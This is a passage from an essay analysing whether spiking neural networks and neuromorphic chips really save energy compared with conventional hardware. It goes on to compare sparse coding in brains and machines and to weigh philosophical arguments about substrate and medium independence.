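If 5% of the inputs are active in each of four steps, the spiking layer performs 200,000 additions. *STEP* (2025), a benchmarking study of spiking versions of transformers, the networks behind most language models, uses 4.6 picojoules for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 for an addition, which are standard values for 32-bit numbers on a 45-nanometre process. With these values, the conventional layer uses 4.6 microjoules and the spiking layer 0.18, about 26 times less. This is because the spiking layer performs a fifth as many operations, and each addition takes about a fifth as much energy as a multiply-accumulate.

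The table shows the comparison recalculated with the earlier 16-bit figures. The assumptions change one at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below it.

| Assumption | Conventional layer (microjoules) | Spiking layer (microjoules) | Conventional ÷ spiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic only | 4.6 | 0.18 | 26 |
| 16-bit arithmetic only | 0.80 | 0.036 | 22 |
| Each use of a weight requires an on-chip read | 8.8 | 1.64 | 5.4 |
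| The conventional layer skips inputs that are zero (80% of them) | 1.76 | 1.64 | 1.1 |
| The conventional layer uses each weight ten times per read | 0.32 | 1.64 | 0.2 |

Lower precision barely changes the ratio, but it makes the absolute saving much smaller. Memory reads reduce the spiking layer's advantage far more. A read uses 8 picojoules whether a multiplication or an addition follows it, so the energy saved by adding instead of multiplying hardly matters. The spiking layer still saves energy by using fewer weights, but a conventional layer can do that too. Many conventional networks set negative values to zero, and a chip can skip the multiplications whose input is zero.

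The result reverses when a chip can reuse weights. An image-processing network applies the same weights to every part of a picture, so a chip can read a weight once and use it many times. It can also reuse that weight across many pictures processed together. Spikes arrive at scattered times, which makes reuse harder, but a spiking chip can recover some of it by storing weights locally between time steps.

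The spiking layer also has to store a running value for each unit, and it uses energy to read and write these values in each of the four steps. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this adds only 0.06 microjoules. If each unit has 64 inputs instead, a million synapses need 15,625 units, and the reads and writes add 1 microjoule.

Even the 5% firing rate is a favorable assumption for the spiking layer. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) considers spiking networks that use rate coding, in which the number of spikes represents a value. If 20% of a layer's inputs are nonzero, the spike rate over four steps must lie between 5% and 20%, and it is 5% only if every active input sends exactly one spike. At the midpoint, 12.5%, the spiking layer in the table would use 4.1 microjoules, over twice as much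 as a conventional layer that skips zeros but does not reuse weights.

The 45-nanometre process also doesn't reflect current conventional hardware. Based on Epoch AI's figure, an H100 would use about 1.4 microjoules for the million multiply-accumulates, less than a third of the 4.6 microjoules that many comparisons assume for the arithmetic alone. A spiking chip made with a newer process would use less energy too, so a fair comparison needs chips of the same generation.

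### How rarely the units must fire

Yan and colleagues asked at what spike rate a spiking network stops saving energy. They compared each spiking network with a conventional network that has the same structure and weight precision. A spiking unit that can fire once per step sends between 0 and *T* spikes over *T* time steps, so its spike count can take *T* + 1 values. The matching conventional unit can represent as many values with $\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil$ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. For five time steps, that is only three bits, and multiplying by a three-bit number takes little energy.

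The energy figures come from a 22-nanometre process, except the figure for sending spikes, which comes from the Loihi chip. An addition uses 0.054 picojoules, while sending a spike to a neighbouring core uses 3 picojoules, about 55 times as much. The conventional counterpart can also send its values in a steady stream, at 0.25 picojoules per bit. Scattered spikes use more energy per bit because each one needs its own address and handling along the way.

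With five time steps, the spiking network used less energy than its twin only if its average spike rate was below 5.7%. With three steps and slightly more precise weights, the limit was 8.2%, and with a single step it was about 30%. These limits apply when 80% of the twin's values are zero.

The 5.7% limit is approximate and depends heavily on the energy figures for moving data. When Yan and colleagues raised and lowered each energy figure by half in turn, changing those for moving data shifted the limit to anywhere from 3.4% to 10.8%, while changing those for arithmetic shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points. Replacing multiplication with addition, often the main argument for spiking networks, therefore makes almost no difference here.

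Yan and colleagues also trained pairs of networks and put the networks' actual spike rates into the model. The energy figures in the table were calculated, not measured on a chip.

| Network and task | Time steps | Spike rate | Spiking energy relative to twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, small images (CIFAR-10) | 7 | 8.2% | 2.24 |
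| RepVGG, large images (ImageNet) | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

In the one case where the spiking network used less energy, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 92% for the version with five time steps. The matching non-spiking network lost about as much accuracy, since two-bit values are also coarse. But making the spiking network more accurate requires more time steps, which eliminate its energy advantage.

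The transformers are so active that transmitting every value, including zeros, is the most efficient option. A spiking transformer then uses 15 steps of one bit each to send a value that its non-spiking twin sends as a single four-bit number, so the ratio is close to 15/4. It was 3.79 for a spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights.

The results also depend on where the units sit on the chip. For a network with 10% activity over four time steps and no reuse of weights, the spiking and conventional versions used equal energy when messages travelled an average of 0.46 hops between cores. Above that distance, the conventional version used less. If the spiking chip could reuse its weights across time steps, the break-even distance rose to 0.67 hops. Two published layouts average 0.64 and 1.5 hops. Assigning units to cores is much like the component placement problem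 in the section on wiring, and a poor placement can cancel the energy saved by sparse activity.

However, Yan and colleagues may overestimate the energy for moving spikes, because their equations count it separately for every connection, whereas Loihi sends a core one message and lets the core copy it to all the targets there. If a bit sent as a spike used no more energy than a bit in a steady stream, the spiking version of VGG16 would use less energy than the non-spiking version in all 12 of the cases they tried. At four times the energy per bit, it would use less in 11 cases, and at the twelvefold difference they consider typical, in only one. On the other hand, they leave out the energy for scheduling events, and this omission probably favours the spiking networks slightly.

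Another remedy is to use fewer spikes per value. A unit can express a value by when it fires instead of how often, so one spike is enough. Under the same model, the spiking network with this code used less energy in seven of 12 cases. Yan and colleagues took the activity from existing networks, so their calculation does not show how accurate a network trained to use the code would be.

Other comparisons differ largely because they assume different amounts of energy for memory access. In *STEP*, a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for arithmetic than a low-precision conventional one, but more in total once memory access was included. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) found that its spiking networks moved slightly more data than conventional ones but still used less energy overall. *STEP* assumes 3.12 picojoules for each bit of memory access, while *Joint A-SNN* assumes 10 to 100 for 64 bits,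 which is 2 to 20 times less per bit. The low energy of a spiking network's additions matters more to the total when memory access uses less energy. *Joint A-SNN* also notes that data movement could become negligible in designs that compute inside the memory itself.

Yan and colleagues cite an earlier objection to counting operations alone. In 2022, Dampfhoffer and colleagues combined limits on spike activity and data reuse with case studies of Eyeriss, a conventional accelerator for neural networks.

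### Measurements on Loihi

*A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reports energy savings of up to three orders of magnitude, citing a survey of Intel's Loihi chip by Davies and colleagues, who work for Intel. They report some very large advantages, but these depend heavily on the task and on the chip Loihi is compared with.

Many of its results are energy-delay products, the energy a chip uses for a task multiplied by the time it takes. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy and finishes in a tenth of the time scores 100 times better. The numbers below therefore reflect both energy use and speed.

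| Task | Compared with | Energy-delay product, times lower on Loihi |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits pixel by pixel, one at a time | GPU | 60,000 |
| The same, with the GPU processing many at once | GPU | 37 |
| Robot navigation | Small GPU for mobile devices | 83 |
| Control of a robot arm that adapts to new loads | Conventional processor (CPU) | about 100 |
| Recognising gestures from an event-based camera | TrueNorth | 50 |

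In the digit task, Loihi's advantage depended heavily on the choice of baseline. A GPU is built to process many inputs together, so giving it one at a time wastes most of its capacity. Letting it work in batches reduced Loihi's advantage by a factor of about 1,600. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a robot has to react to each new input immediately, whereas a data centre can usually wait for a batch. In the navigation task, Loihi and the small GPU ran at similar speeds, so most of the 83-fold difference must come from energy.

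Conventional networks converted to spikes did less well. They used up to 100 times less energy on Loihi than on the reference hardware, but large ones ran much more slowly. Deeper networks need more time steps to reach full accuracy, and with rate coding each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the number of steps. For conventional feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, the survey's abstract describes the benefit as "modest if any".

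Davies and colleagues also argue that a spiking chip such as Loihi saves energy by performing far fewer operations, not because adding takes less energy than multiplying. One synaptic operation on Loihi uses more energy than a multiply-accumulate on a typical accelerator built for conventional networks, because Loihi's circuits have to handle irregular connections and unpredictable timing. Loihi can perform few enough operations to make up the difference when the input is sparse, or when engineers train the network from the start to use few spikes. The largest such network that beat a GPU used 2,320 cores, or at least 19 chips, to answer questions about short texts.

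Some of the best results come from sparse coding, the task of describing an input with only a few active units. In a locally competitive algorithm, units that each stand for a visual feature inhibit one another until the network settles with only a few active, and those few describe the image. Loihi did this with much less energy and time than a CPU, and its solutions were within about 1% of the best possible. But the CPU was a desktop model from 2014, and for larger images its version of the calculation, unlike Loihi's, did not exploit the repeated structure of the image patches. TrueNorth ran the same algorithm at similar power but took at least a million times as long, so low power does not necessarily mean that a chip uses little energy to finish a task.

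These chips still use far more power per unit than neurons do and have room for far fewer connections. Pohoiki Springs, which combines 768 Loihi chips with about 100 million units, typically uses under 300 watts, or up to 3 microwatts per unit. By Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron uses about 0.0002 microwatts, some 15,000 times less, and has 17,500 synapses. If Loihi's units shared its memory equally, each would have room for about a thousand one-bit weights.

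All of these measurements concern the first Loihi. Intel introduced its successor, Loihi 2, in September 2021, on a much newer manufacturing process (Cutress, 2021, *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies*). Intel later combined many Loihi 2 chips in a research system called Hala Point. The measurements are therefore a poor guide to the best that spiking hardware can do now, though they are also a poor guide to what current GPUs and CPUs can do.

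### Where engineers depart from the brain

SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two systems from the European Human Brain Project, were meant to speed up simulations for neuroscientists rather than to save energy. SpiNNaker runs its neurons as software on many small processors, while BrainScaleS imitates them with analog circuits. According to Davies and colleagues, it has been hard to show that either is useful for making discoveries about the brain.

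Intel's engineers wanted to save energy, and they copied only some features of the brain. Loihi has three conventional processors at the edge of its grid, which convert data and handle tasks too infrequent to justify special circuits. Some of its messages also carry a number, so an event can vary in size, unlike a neuron's all-or-nothing spike. Loihi 2 uses these graded events more.

Graded events make sense on a chip because every message has to carry an address. Sending one of eight levels as a count of spikes takes up to seven 32-bit messages, or 224 bits. A graded event sends the same value as a three-bit number in a single message, which the chip routes only once. The fly photoreceptors described earlier also use graded signals, but over short distances. A graded voltage would fade over longer distances, so axons rely on spikes, whereas a digital chip can send a number any distance without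 it fading.

After TrueNorth, IBM built NorthPole, a chip for conventional neural networks that also keeps memory close to the arithmetic but uses no spikes. Short distances between memory and computation can save energy on either kind of chip, and Yan and colleagues give that benefit to both of the matched designs they compare. Spikes also let a chip skip work for silent inputs. A conventional chip that skips zeros does much the same, so spikes save extra energy mainly when activity is very low and delivering each spike takes little energy.

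## An energy constraint and the coding pattern it leaves

Animals that are short of energy may evolve neurons that rarely spike. Engineers can build the same pattern into a machine that has all the energy it could use, so a low firing rate alone does not show that a system is short of energy.

### Five things a brain and a chip could share

The activity pattern is the easiest to observe because a recording of the spikes is enough to establish it. Examples are a low firing rate, a sparse code (one in which only a small fraction of the available neurons is active for any one stimulus), and a code that mostly carries what is unexpected.

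A brain and a chip could also share the trade-off that makes the pattern worthwhile, in which more activity conveys more information but uses more energy. The pattern can occur without this trade-off. For example, 95% of the units in a simulated network may be silent at each step, but this saves no energy if the processor does the same arithmetic for silent units as for active ones.

Brains and machines may also share a history in which energy costs helped produce the pattern. According to the review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, efficient codes can develop over generations through evolution or within one lifetime through learning. In machines, energy costs can also act through engineers' choices. The trade-off can exist without such a history. For example, training for accuracy alone might leave most of a network's units silent, and an engineer might later move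 the network to an event-driven chip. The silence would then save energy even though energy costs did not help produce it.

Present adjustment means that a system's coding pattern would change if its energy supply changed. A system can have this capacity while its supply is steady, just as a thermostat can respond to cold even while the room stays warm. If a past energy constraint shaped the pattern, the system may still lack this capacity. For example, a network may fire rarely because its designers had a strict power budget, yet fire at the same rate when its battery is nearly empty.

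Finally, the system's own survival may depend on its energy supply, which is the metabolic dependence defined at the start. A system can adjust to a low energy supply without this dependence. Many phones dim their screens when the battery runs low, but a phone with a flat battery is undamaged and works again once charged.

These features are not a sequence in which each one requires the one before it. A liver cell dies without energy but has no neural code.

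### Changing the price or supply of energy

A recording of spikes shows only the pattern, so finding the other features requires an intervention. An experimenter can change how much energy is available or how much each spike or bit uses, then record what changes, how fast, and whether the system itself, natural selection or a designer made the change. The input has to stay the same throughout, because a code that is efficient for one set of scenes is inefficient for another, and a change of scenes may by itself change the activity.

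A smaller supply and a higher price are closely related. In the model of the underfed cortex that Hung and colleagues built, precision is proportional to $g\,d^2$, where *g* is the height of the tuning curves and 1/*d* their width. Because the firing rate is constant, *d* rises in step with *g*, so the logarithm of precision is 3 log *g* plus a constant. Finding the best code within an energy limit *E* then means maximising

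$$3\log g - \lambda\,(g - E)$$

The multiplier λ is the extra information that one more unit of energy would provide if noise stayed the same. At the optimum, *g* equals *E* and λ equals 3/*E*, so a 24% cut in the energy supply raises λ by 32%.

In this model, the energy supply determines how much weight energy use gets, whereas designers of artificial networks can choose that weight. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction (2026)* describes a spiking network that reconstructs images from the activity of cells in the retina. Its training includes a penalty, also weighted by a number λ, on the average fraction of units that fire. Raising λ moves the network towards lower energy use and lower accuracy. The penalty works even if the computer that trains the network has unlimited power. Changing λ after training has no effect until someone retrains the network.

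The speed of a change is not enough to identify who made it. An engineer can send new settings to a chip within a second, while a mouse may need days to adjust its own neurons.

The table applies these distinctions to six cases. "Past energy costs" includes costs that researchers only calculated.

| Case | Does the pattern save energy? | Did past energy costs shape it? | Does it adjust to the energy supply? | Does survival depend on the supply? |
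|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network on a graphics processor | Usually not | Through designers' aims | No | No |
| Network trained to minimise an energy measure | Only by the measure | Through training | No | No |
| Spiking chip on mains power | Yes, if activity is low enough | Through designers' aims | Usually not | No |
| Food-restricted mouse | Yes | Probably, through evolution | Yes | Yes |
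| Well-fed mouse | Yes | Probably, through evolution | Yes, if food runs short | Yes |
| Cultured neurons | Yes, if they fire rarely | Probably, through evolution | Unclear | Yes |

### A spiking network on a graphics processor

*SpikingBrain (2025)* describes two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, that its researchers converted from a conventional model and ran on GPUs. The conversion replaces each value *x* that passes between layers with a whole number of spikes:

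$$s = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{V_{th}}\right), \qquad V_{th} = \frac{\text{average of } |x|}{k}$$

If *k* is 2, a value three times the average size becomes a count of 6. A spiking chip could send this as the binary number 110, which takes two spikes and one silent step. With this scheme, about 69% of the steps in the smaller model would be silent.

On the GPU, however, the program calculates with the 6 directly and never produces the separate spikes, so the sparse pattern describes what another kind of chip could send. Running the steps one by one on the GPU would not help. *Efficient and Effective Time-Series Forecasting with Spiking Neural Networks (2024)* explains that a GPU still handles every zero and one as a 32-bit number, and that the running time grows with the number of steps. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron (2026)* notes that spiking networks often use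 more energy than conventional networks on ordinary GPUs.

The smaller SpikingBrain model started answering a very long prompt 26.5 times faster than a conventional one, but this was due to a more efficient form of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another. For energy, the paper estimates that the arithmetic on a clockless chip would use 97.7% less than 16-bit multiplication and 85% less than 8-bit multiplication. But only 18.4% of the channels send no spikes, so the chip could skip only that share of its weight reads. If reading a weight takes far more energy than using it, as in the figures in the previous section, the total saving over an 8-bit conventional network would be closer to 18% than to 85%. *SpikingBrain* acknowledges that its estimates rest on idealised assumptions, and *SpikingBrain2.0 (2026)*, on the successor model, still describes large energy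 gains as achievable "in principle".

The threshold $V_{th}$ rises and falls with the average size of the values, which keeps the number of spikes steady. This adjustment responds to the input rather than to the energy supply, so if the price of electricity doubled, the model would run as before unless an engineer chose a smaller *k* or a different chip.

On a suitable chip, the network's inactivity could save energy without any change to its weights, so the trade-off depends on both the network and the hardware. It also depends on how active the network is. *Sustainable AI* reports a hardware comparison in which a spiking version of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used less energy than the conventional version only below about 0.4 spikes per synapse.

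### A network trained to minimise an energy measure

Predictive coding is a theory of perception in which the brain suppresses the input it expects, leaving mostly the unexpected part. Modellers usually build this mechanism into a network by hand. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether it would develop in a network trained only to use little energy.

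Their network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image, and any unit could excite or inhibit any other. It received sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, which started at a random digit and went from 9 back to 0. Training could change the connections between units but not the input from the image, so the network could not save energy by ignoring the digits. Each step followed three equations:

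$$p_t = W h_{t-1}, \qquad a_t = p_t + x_t, \qquad h_t = \max(0, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the pixel brightness, $h_{t-1}$ is the units' previous output, *W* holds the connection strengths, and $p_t$ is the input that the units receive from one another. Training minimised the average absolute value of $a_t$.

If a pixel's brightness is 0.8, the other units must supply −0.8 to make $a_t$ zero. They have to work this out from earlier images, so the network can do well only by anticipating the next digit. The trained networks suppressed the pixels of the expected digit, and did so more precisely as the sequence went on.

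Some units also specialised without being programmed to. On average, about 17 units met the researchers' criteria for carrying predictions and 552 for signalling surprises. When the researchers switched off the prediction units, energy use by their measure still fell after the first image, but then stopped falling. Switching off the same number of other units had little effect. Sequences of colour photographs gave similar results, but with only about two prediction units per network.

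The result depends heavily on what the researchers chose to minimise. The size of $x_t + p_t$ is also the error of a prediction, so a network that minimises it learns to predict its input almost by definition. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that in their setting there is "little to no difference" between saving energy and reducing prediction error. They reply that separate prediction units and error units developed even though the training goal did not require them. That is a good reply about the specialisation, but it does not make the prediction itself a surprising consequence of saving energy.

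The training goal is also an imperfect measure of the brain's energy use. It counts an input of −0.8 to a dark pixel's unit as much as an excitatory input of the same size, even though the unit sends no output. In neurons, inhibitory currents take far less energy to reverse than excitatory ones. Training on output alone did not solve the problem, because those networks silenced their units through strong, indiscriminate inhibition, and their total energy use was higher when the researchers included synaptic transmission.

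Calculated rather than real energy use shaped the network's connections. An ordinary computer does about the same work whether a unit's value is 0 or 0.8, so the trained network probably used no less electricity than an untrained one. Its predictions saved energy only by the researchers' measure. A system can therefore have a history of being shaped by energy use without ever facing a real trade-off.

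Ali and colleagues varied the weight of spikes in their energy measure from zero to ten times its usual value, and their comparison with the other networks held up. But they applied the measure only to networks they had already trained, so this change affected the scores and not the networks themselves.

In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) later minimised the same quantity in a network that received patches of natural scenes and signals about upcoming eye movements. The network learned to predict what each movement would bring into view. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) applied the approach to spiking neurons.

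### A spiking chip on mains power

Avoiding a spike saves a chip the same amount of energy whether it runs on a battery or mains power. Mains power therefore removes the scarcity of energy but not the trade-off between spiking and saving energy. If the power fails, an ordinary spiking chip stops rather than using energy more economically. If electricity becomes more expensive, the owner pays more, and the firing rate changes only if an engineer changes it.

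Calle-Ortiz, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems*, designed a spiking network for wearable devices that would adjust to its supply. An energy monitor would set the units' firing threshold θ by a simple rule:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta A(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\theta) \le E$$

The device uses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy *A* while keeping the number of spikes *S* within the budget *E*. Most spiking networks cannot do this because their accuracy drops sharply when the threshold changes. On one set of motion recordings, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 cut a standard network's accuracy at recognising activities from 84.7% to 20.2%.

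To prevent this, the researchers varied the threshold at random during training. The best resulting network reached 83.7% accuracy at a threshold of 1.6, with 70% fewer spikes than the standard network at its usual threshold. Savings on two other sets of recordings were smaller, and at low thresholds many of the new networks fired more than the standard one. The researchers set the thresholds themselves in these tests, so the results show that the network tolerates adjustment but don't show whether a battery monitor can control it well.

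Even with a working monitor, the device would survive a flat battery, just as a phone does.

### Underfed and well-fed mice

Changing a mouse's food supply alters its neurons indirectly, through its body, over days or weeks. The leptin experiments by Padamsey and colleagues showed that the neurons respond to a signal about the food supply rather than to the supply itself.

The wearable device would rely on its energy monitor as the mouse relies on leptin, and either signal can be wrong. A monitor that reads too high lets the battery go flat early, and the owner recharges it. But if a starving mouse has too much leptin, its brain may keep using energy that the body cannot spare, and the mouse will die if its reserves run out.

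Neurons in well-fed mice fire no more often than those in underfed mice, so food supply does not set the firing rate over this range. If energy explains the low rate at all, the cause must be either the scarcity that the mice's ancestors faced or a limit that eating more does not remove.

The brain's energy supply is probably limited even when food is plentiful, because blood vessels can deliver only so much glucose and oxygen, and mitochondria can make ATP only so fast. Under Lennie's energy budget, neurons in the human neocortex cannot average several spikes per second, however much a person eats. But this supply capacity also evolved, and past food scarcity may be why it is no greater. A well-fed mouse's sparse code could therefore be partly a result of its ancestors' food scarcity, even if a present limit on energy supply also keeps it sparse.

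This makes it hard to say that a mouse's code is a genuine product of an energy constraint while a chip's only copies the symptom. If past scarcity is enough for the mouse's code to qualify, the chip's may qualify on similar grounds, because its designers worked to a power limit. If the scarcity must be current, a well-fed mouse also shows only the symptom, and its status would change with its food supply.

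A more useful difference between the well-fed mouse and the chip is what would happen in a shortage. The mouse would adjust its neurons and, if the shortage lasted, die. This is true of the mouse even when food is plentiful, and it doesn't depend on the mouse's ancestors, since an exact copy assembled today would respond the same way. But neither fact is visible in the sparse code, so we can infer little from their shared code about whether the mouse and the chip share anything else on the list.

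### Neurons in a dish

Like neurons in an animal, cultured neurons use energy to pump out sodium after every spike, and they die without the glucose in the fluid that a technician regularly replaces. But a culture with no senses has no scenes to represent, so even if its neurons rarely fire, they don't necessarily have a sparse code.

It is less clear whether such neurons would adjust to a shortage, because a dish has no body fat to release leptin. Brain slices offer a clue, though they are not cultures. Padamsey and colleagues kept slices from underfed mice in a glucose-rich fluid, and the neurons still showed the main electrical changes found in the living mice. The changes outlasted the scarcity, much as a well-fed mouse may keep a code that evolved when food was scarcer.

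Researchers could run a cleaner experiment in cultured neurons by lowering the glucose for several days, with and without added leptin, and measuring the synaptic currents. If the currents shrank without a change in leptin, the cells would be adjusting to the glucose supply by themselves. If the currents shrank only when leptin fell, the adjustment would depend on a signal that normally comes from the rest of the body.

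Cultured neurons still depend on their food even though a technician supplies it, as laboratory mice do. But a mouse's brain helps to obtain its energy by controlling walking to the food and eating it, whereas the spikes in an ordinary culture don't affect when the next glucose arrives.

### Sharks and submarines

Sharks and many submarines have smooth, tapered bodies, which reduce drag and so save energy. The shark's shape presumably evolved because sharks that wasted less energy left more offspring, whereas engineers chose the submarine's shape. Many philosophers hold that the function of a biological trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a noise. An artefact's function is usually thought to come from the purposes of its designers or users.

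Both selected and designed functions can persist without a present need. Reducing drag is still a function of a shark's shape when the shark is fed daily in an aquarium, and of a submarine's hull when the submarine is in a museum. Likewise, saving energy can still be a function of sparse firing in a well-fed mouse or in a chip on mains power. A function that persists when energy is plentiful could therefore be either selected or designed.

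Sharks that used too much energy were themselves more likely to starve or to leave few young, whereas a submarine's owner pays for the extra fuel that a poor hull requires. The owner of a chip that fires too much likewise pays for the extra energy it uses.

Trained networks are between the two. No engineer wired the prediction units in the network that Ali and colleagues trained. The units developed because training kept changes that lowered a score, somewhat as natural selection keeps variants that survive. But people chose the score, and a network that scored badly lost nothing it needed to continue existing.

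The resemblance between a spiking chip and a cortex is also at best weak evidence that energy limits produced sparse spiking in both, because engineers took the idea from the brain. If they had arrived at it knowing nothing about neurons, the resemblance would be good evidence that energy limits favour such codes. In the same way, dolphins independently evolved a body shape much like a shark's from ancestors that lived on land, and this is good evidence that drag matters to fast swimmers.

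## Whether energy costs tie thinking to living tissue

If thinking took far too much energy in any material except living tissue, in practice only living things could think. This would count against substrate independence, the view that thinking can occur in any material with the right organisation, much as vinyl and a memory card can hold the same song. Most functionalists accept substrate independence, but functionalism doesn't strictly require it, since only one material might be able to play the causal roles that make up a mind.

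### Thagard's argument

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued from energy against substrate independence, in four steps:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Much of the theory of computing rests on the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape and no power source. Proofs about what such a machine can compute don't show how long a real machine would take or how much energy it would use.

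Thagard supports the second premise by comparing brains with computers. Neurons run on glucose from the blood and chips on electricity, and the two differ greatly in how much they can do per joule. He adds that differences in quantity can become differences in kind. For example, an animal whose brain works too slowly will not recognise a predator in time.

He calls the argument a sketch and concedes that "depends on" may not be transitive, meaning that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. For example, a commuter's arrival depends on the bus, and the bus depends on its driver, but another driver would get the commuter there just as well. He concludes that substrate independence fails in important real cases, but not necessarily in all of them, and that artificial intelligence remains possible.

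Thagard uses "A depends on B" to mean that changes in B cause important changes in A. The argument therefore needs evidence that changing the material changes the thinking itself, not only how much energy it uses.

### Does a different cost mean a different function?

Let *c*(*F*, *M*) be the energy that it takes to perform a function *F* in a material *M*, and let *B* be the energy available. The material can do the job only if

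$$c(F, M) \le B$$

Thagard's examples show that *c* varies greatly between systems. Substrate independence says that *F* can be the same in different materials, which is compatible with any variation in *c*. Comparing two systems' energy use makes sense only if *F* is the same in both. For example, Loihi's advantage over a CPU at sparse coding, described earlier, is worth reporting because both chips solved the same problem.

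Loihi and the CPU it was compared with are both made of silicon transistors, but they differ in where they keep their memory and when their circuits switch. The comparison therefore shows that energy use depends on design, and it provides little evidence about material. This weakens Thagard's argument, which treats the efficiency of neuromorphic chips as evidence that information processing depends on its substrate.

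He also holds that these chips still differ from brains, partly because they lack glial cells and the brain's range of transmitters. He therefore thinks that running a model of the brain on such a chip doesn't reproduce the same mental process in a different material. He may be right, but the missing glial cells are a difference in mechanism. Whether that difference matters depends on what glial cells contribute to thinking, which their energy use doesn't show.

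Energy can change a function by limiting its speed. Cao (2022) points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that timing partly determines what kind of behaviour something is. For example, a robot that takes an hour to notice a falling rock isn't avoiding rocks. Sometimes more power or more chips will restore the speed. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on conventional computers, about 30 million times the brain's 17 watts. A large power station can supply that. The power requirement is a good reason not to build the network, but it isn't evidence that the network would think differently from one that used less power.

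Thagard's argument would be stronger if it explained why a material that makes thinking cheap should also do something that other materials cannot copy.

### Practical medium independence

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta proposes such an explanation in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026). Chirimuuta names Thagard as a forerunner but starts from a different concept, medium independence. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term for formal systems, which stay the same whatever embodies them. In Morse code, for example, only the difference between long and short signals matters, so a lamp and a buzzer can send the same message. A conference abstract, *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026), gives digestion as a contrasting case, because a gut has to work on actual food.

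Medium independence in principle can mean very little in practice. A mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. Chirimuuta therefore defines practical medium independence, which requires two things of a system:

- Some formal description of the system can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
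- That description is rich enough to account for all the capacities that researchers have found in the system.

"Fundamentally different" refers to the differences between inorganic chemistry, carbon-based chemistry and the biochemistry of living cells. "Feasible" means possible under the laws of nature with resources humans can reasonably expect to have, leaving aside imagined technologies. Only the brain's cognitive capacities count.

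An old analog calculating machine with a metal disc passes the test, since a rigid plastic disc would do the same job. Chirimuuta thinks the brain fails, because no single description of it meets both conditions. Engineers can easily run a spiking network in silicon, but such networks leave out the chemistry of learning and learn at very different rates from animals. A description of every molecule might account for everything, but nobody could run it. Cao says that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond has a "massive computational cost".

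The second condition is so demanding that a machine that reproduced every human capacity except the sense of smell would fail it, yet people who cannot smell have minds. So if the brain is practically medium dependent, it follows that only living tissue can do everything a human brain does, not that only living tissue can have a mind.

### The resource argument

Few of the capacities in question are understood chemically in enough detail to show that no other material could provide them, so Chirimuuta argues from evolution. An enormously wasteful nervous system could not have evolved. Signalling takes less energy when it uses more of its material's own properties, but this also makes it harder to reproduce in another material. The brain's functioning therefore probably depends on living cells.

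She illustrates the saving with a forearm used as a signal. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If an observer can tell *n* angles apart, it carries

$$\log_2 n\ \text{bits}$$

so 16 angles give four bits from the same arm. The extra information comes from the way an elbow moves, and a flag or a candle could not take over the code unchanged. It also comes with more mistakes, because neighbouring angles are easy to confuse.

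In an earlier essay, *The case against medium independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) imagines sending messages through the positions of sheep on a hillside. Electric fences could keep the sheep on fixed paths. The code would then work with goats or any other movable objects, but someone would have to build and power the fences. Alternatively, the sender and receiver could do without fences by gradually adapting their code to the way the sheep wander. Goats would wander differently, however, so using them instead would change the messages.

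The sheep analogy omits the fact that free sheep also move because of the weather. Unless the message is about the weather, the receiver has to ignore that part of their movement. A code that ignores it begins to separate the sheep's relevant properties from their irrelevant ones, which was the purpose of the fences. Chirimuuta accepts that a signalling system must limit noise, and denies only that evolution had any reason to make the brain programmable or transferable.

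She also notes that computers use energy to keep irrelevant properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. But mammals also use a great deal of energy to keep their bodies, including their brains, at a steady temperature.

The premise about evolution is well supported in a modest form, since neural tissue uses a lot of energy and animals have limited food. Chirimuuta claims only that a medium-independent brain would be far less efficient, not that the brain is as efficient as it could be. For figures on how much less efficient, she cites Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who has compared analog and digital computation.

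### When analog computation is cheaper

A cell can represent numbers as amounts of protein and add them, much as Mead's analog circuits add currents. In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) calculated how much energy a yeast cell would use for analog and for digital addition.

In the analog version, two genes make the same protein, and the total amount of protein is the sum. Two genes are enough at any precision, but molecules appear and break down at random, which adds random error to the sum. Relative to the total, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of molecules, so the cell needs four times as many molecules to halve it and gain one bit of precision.

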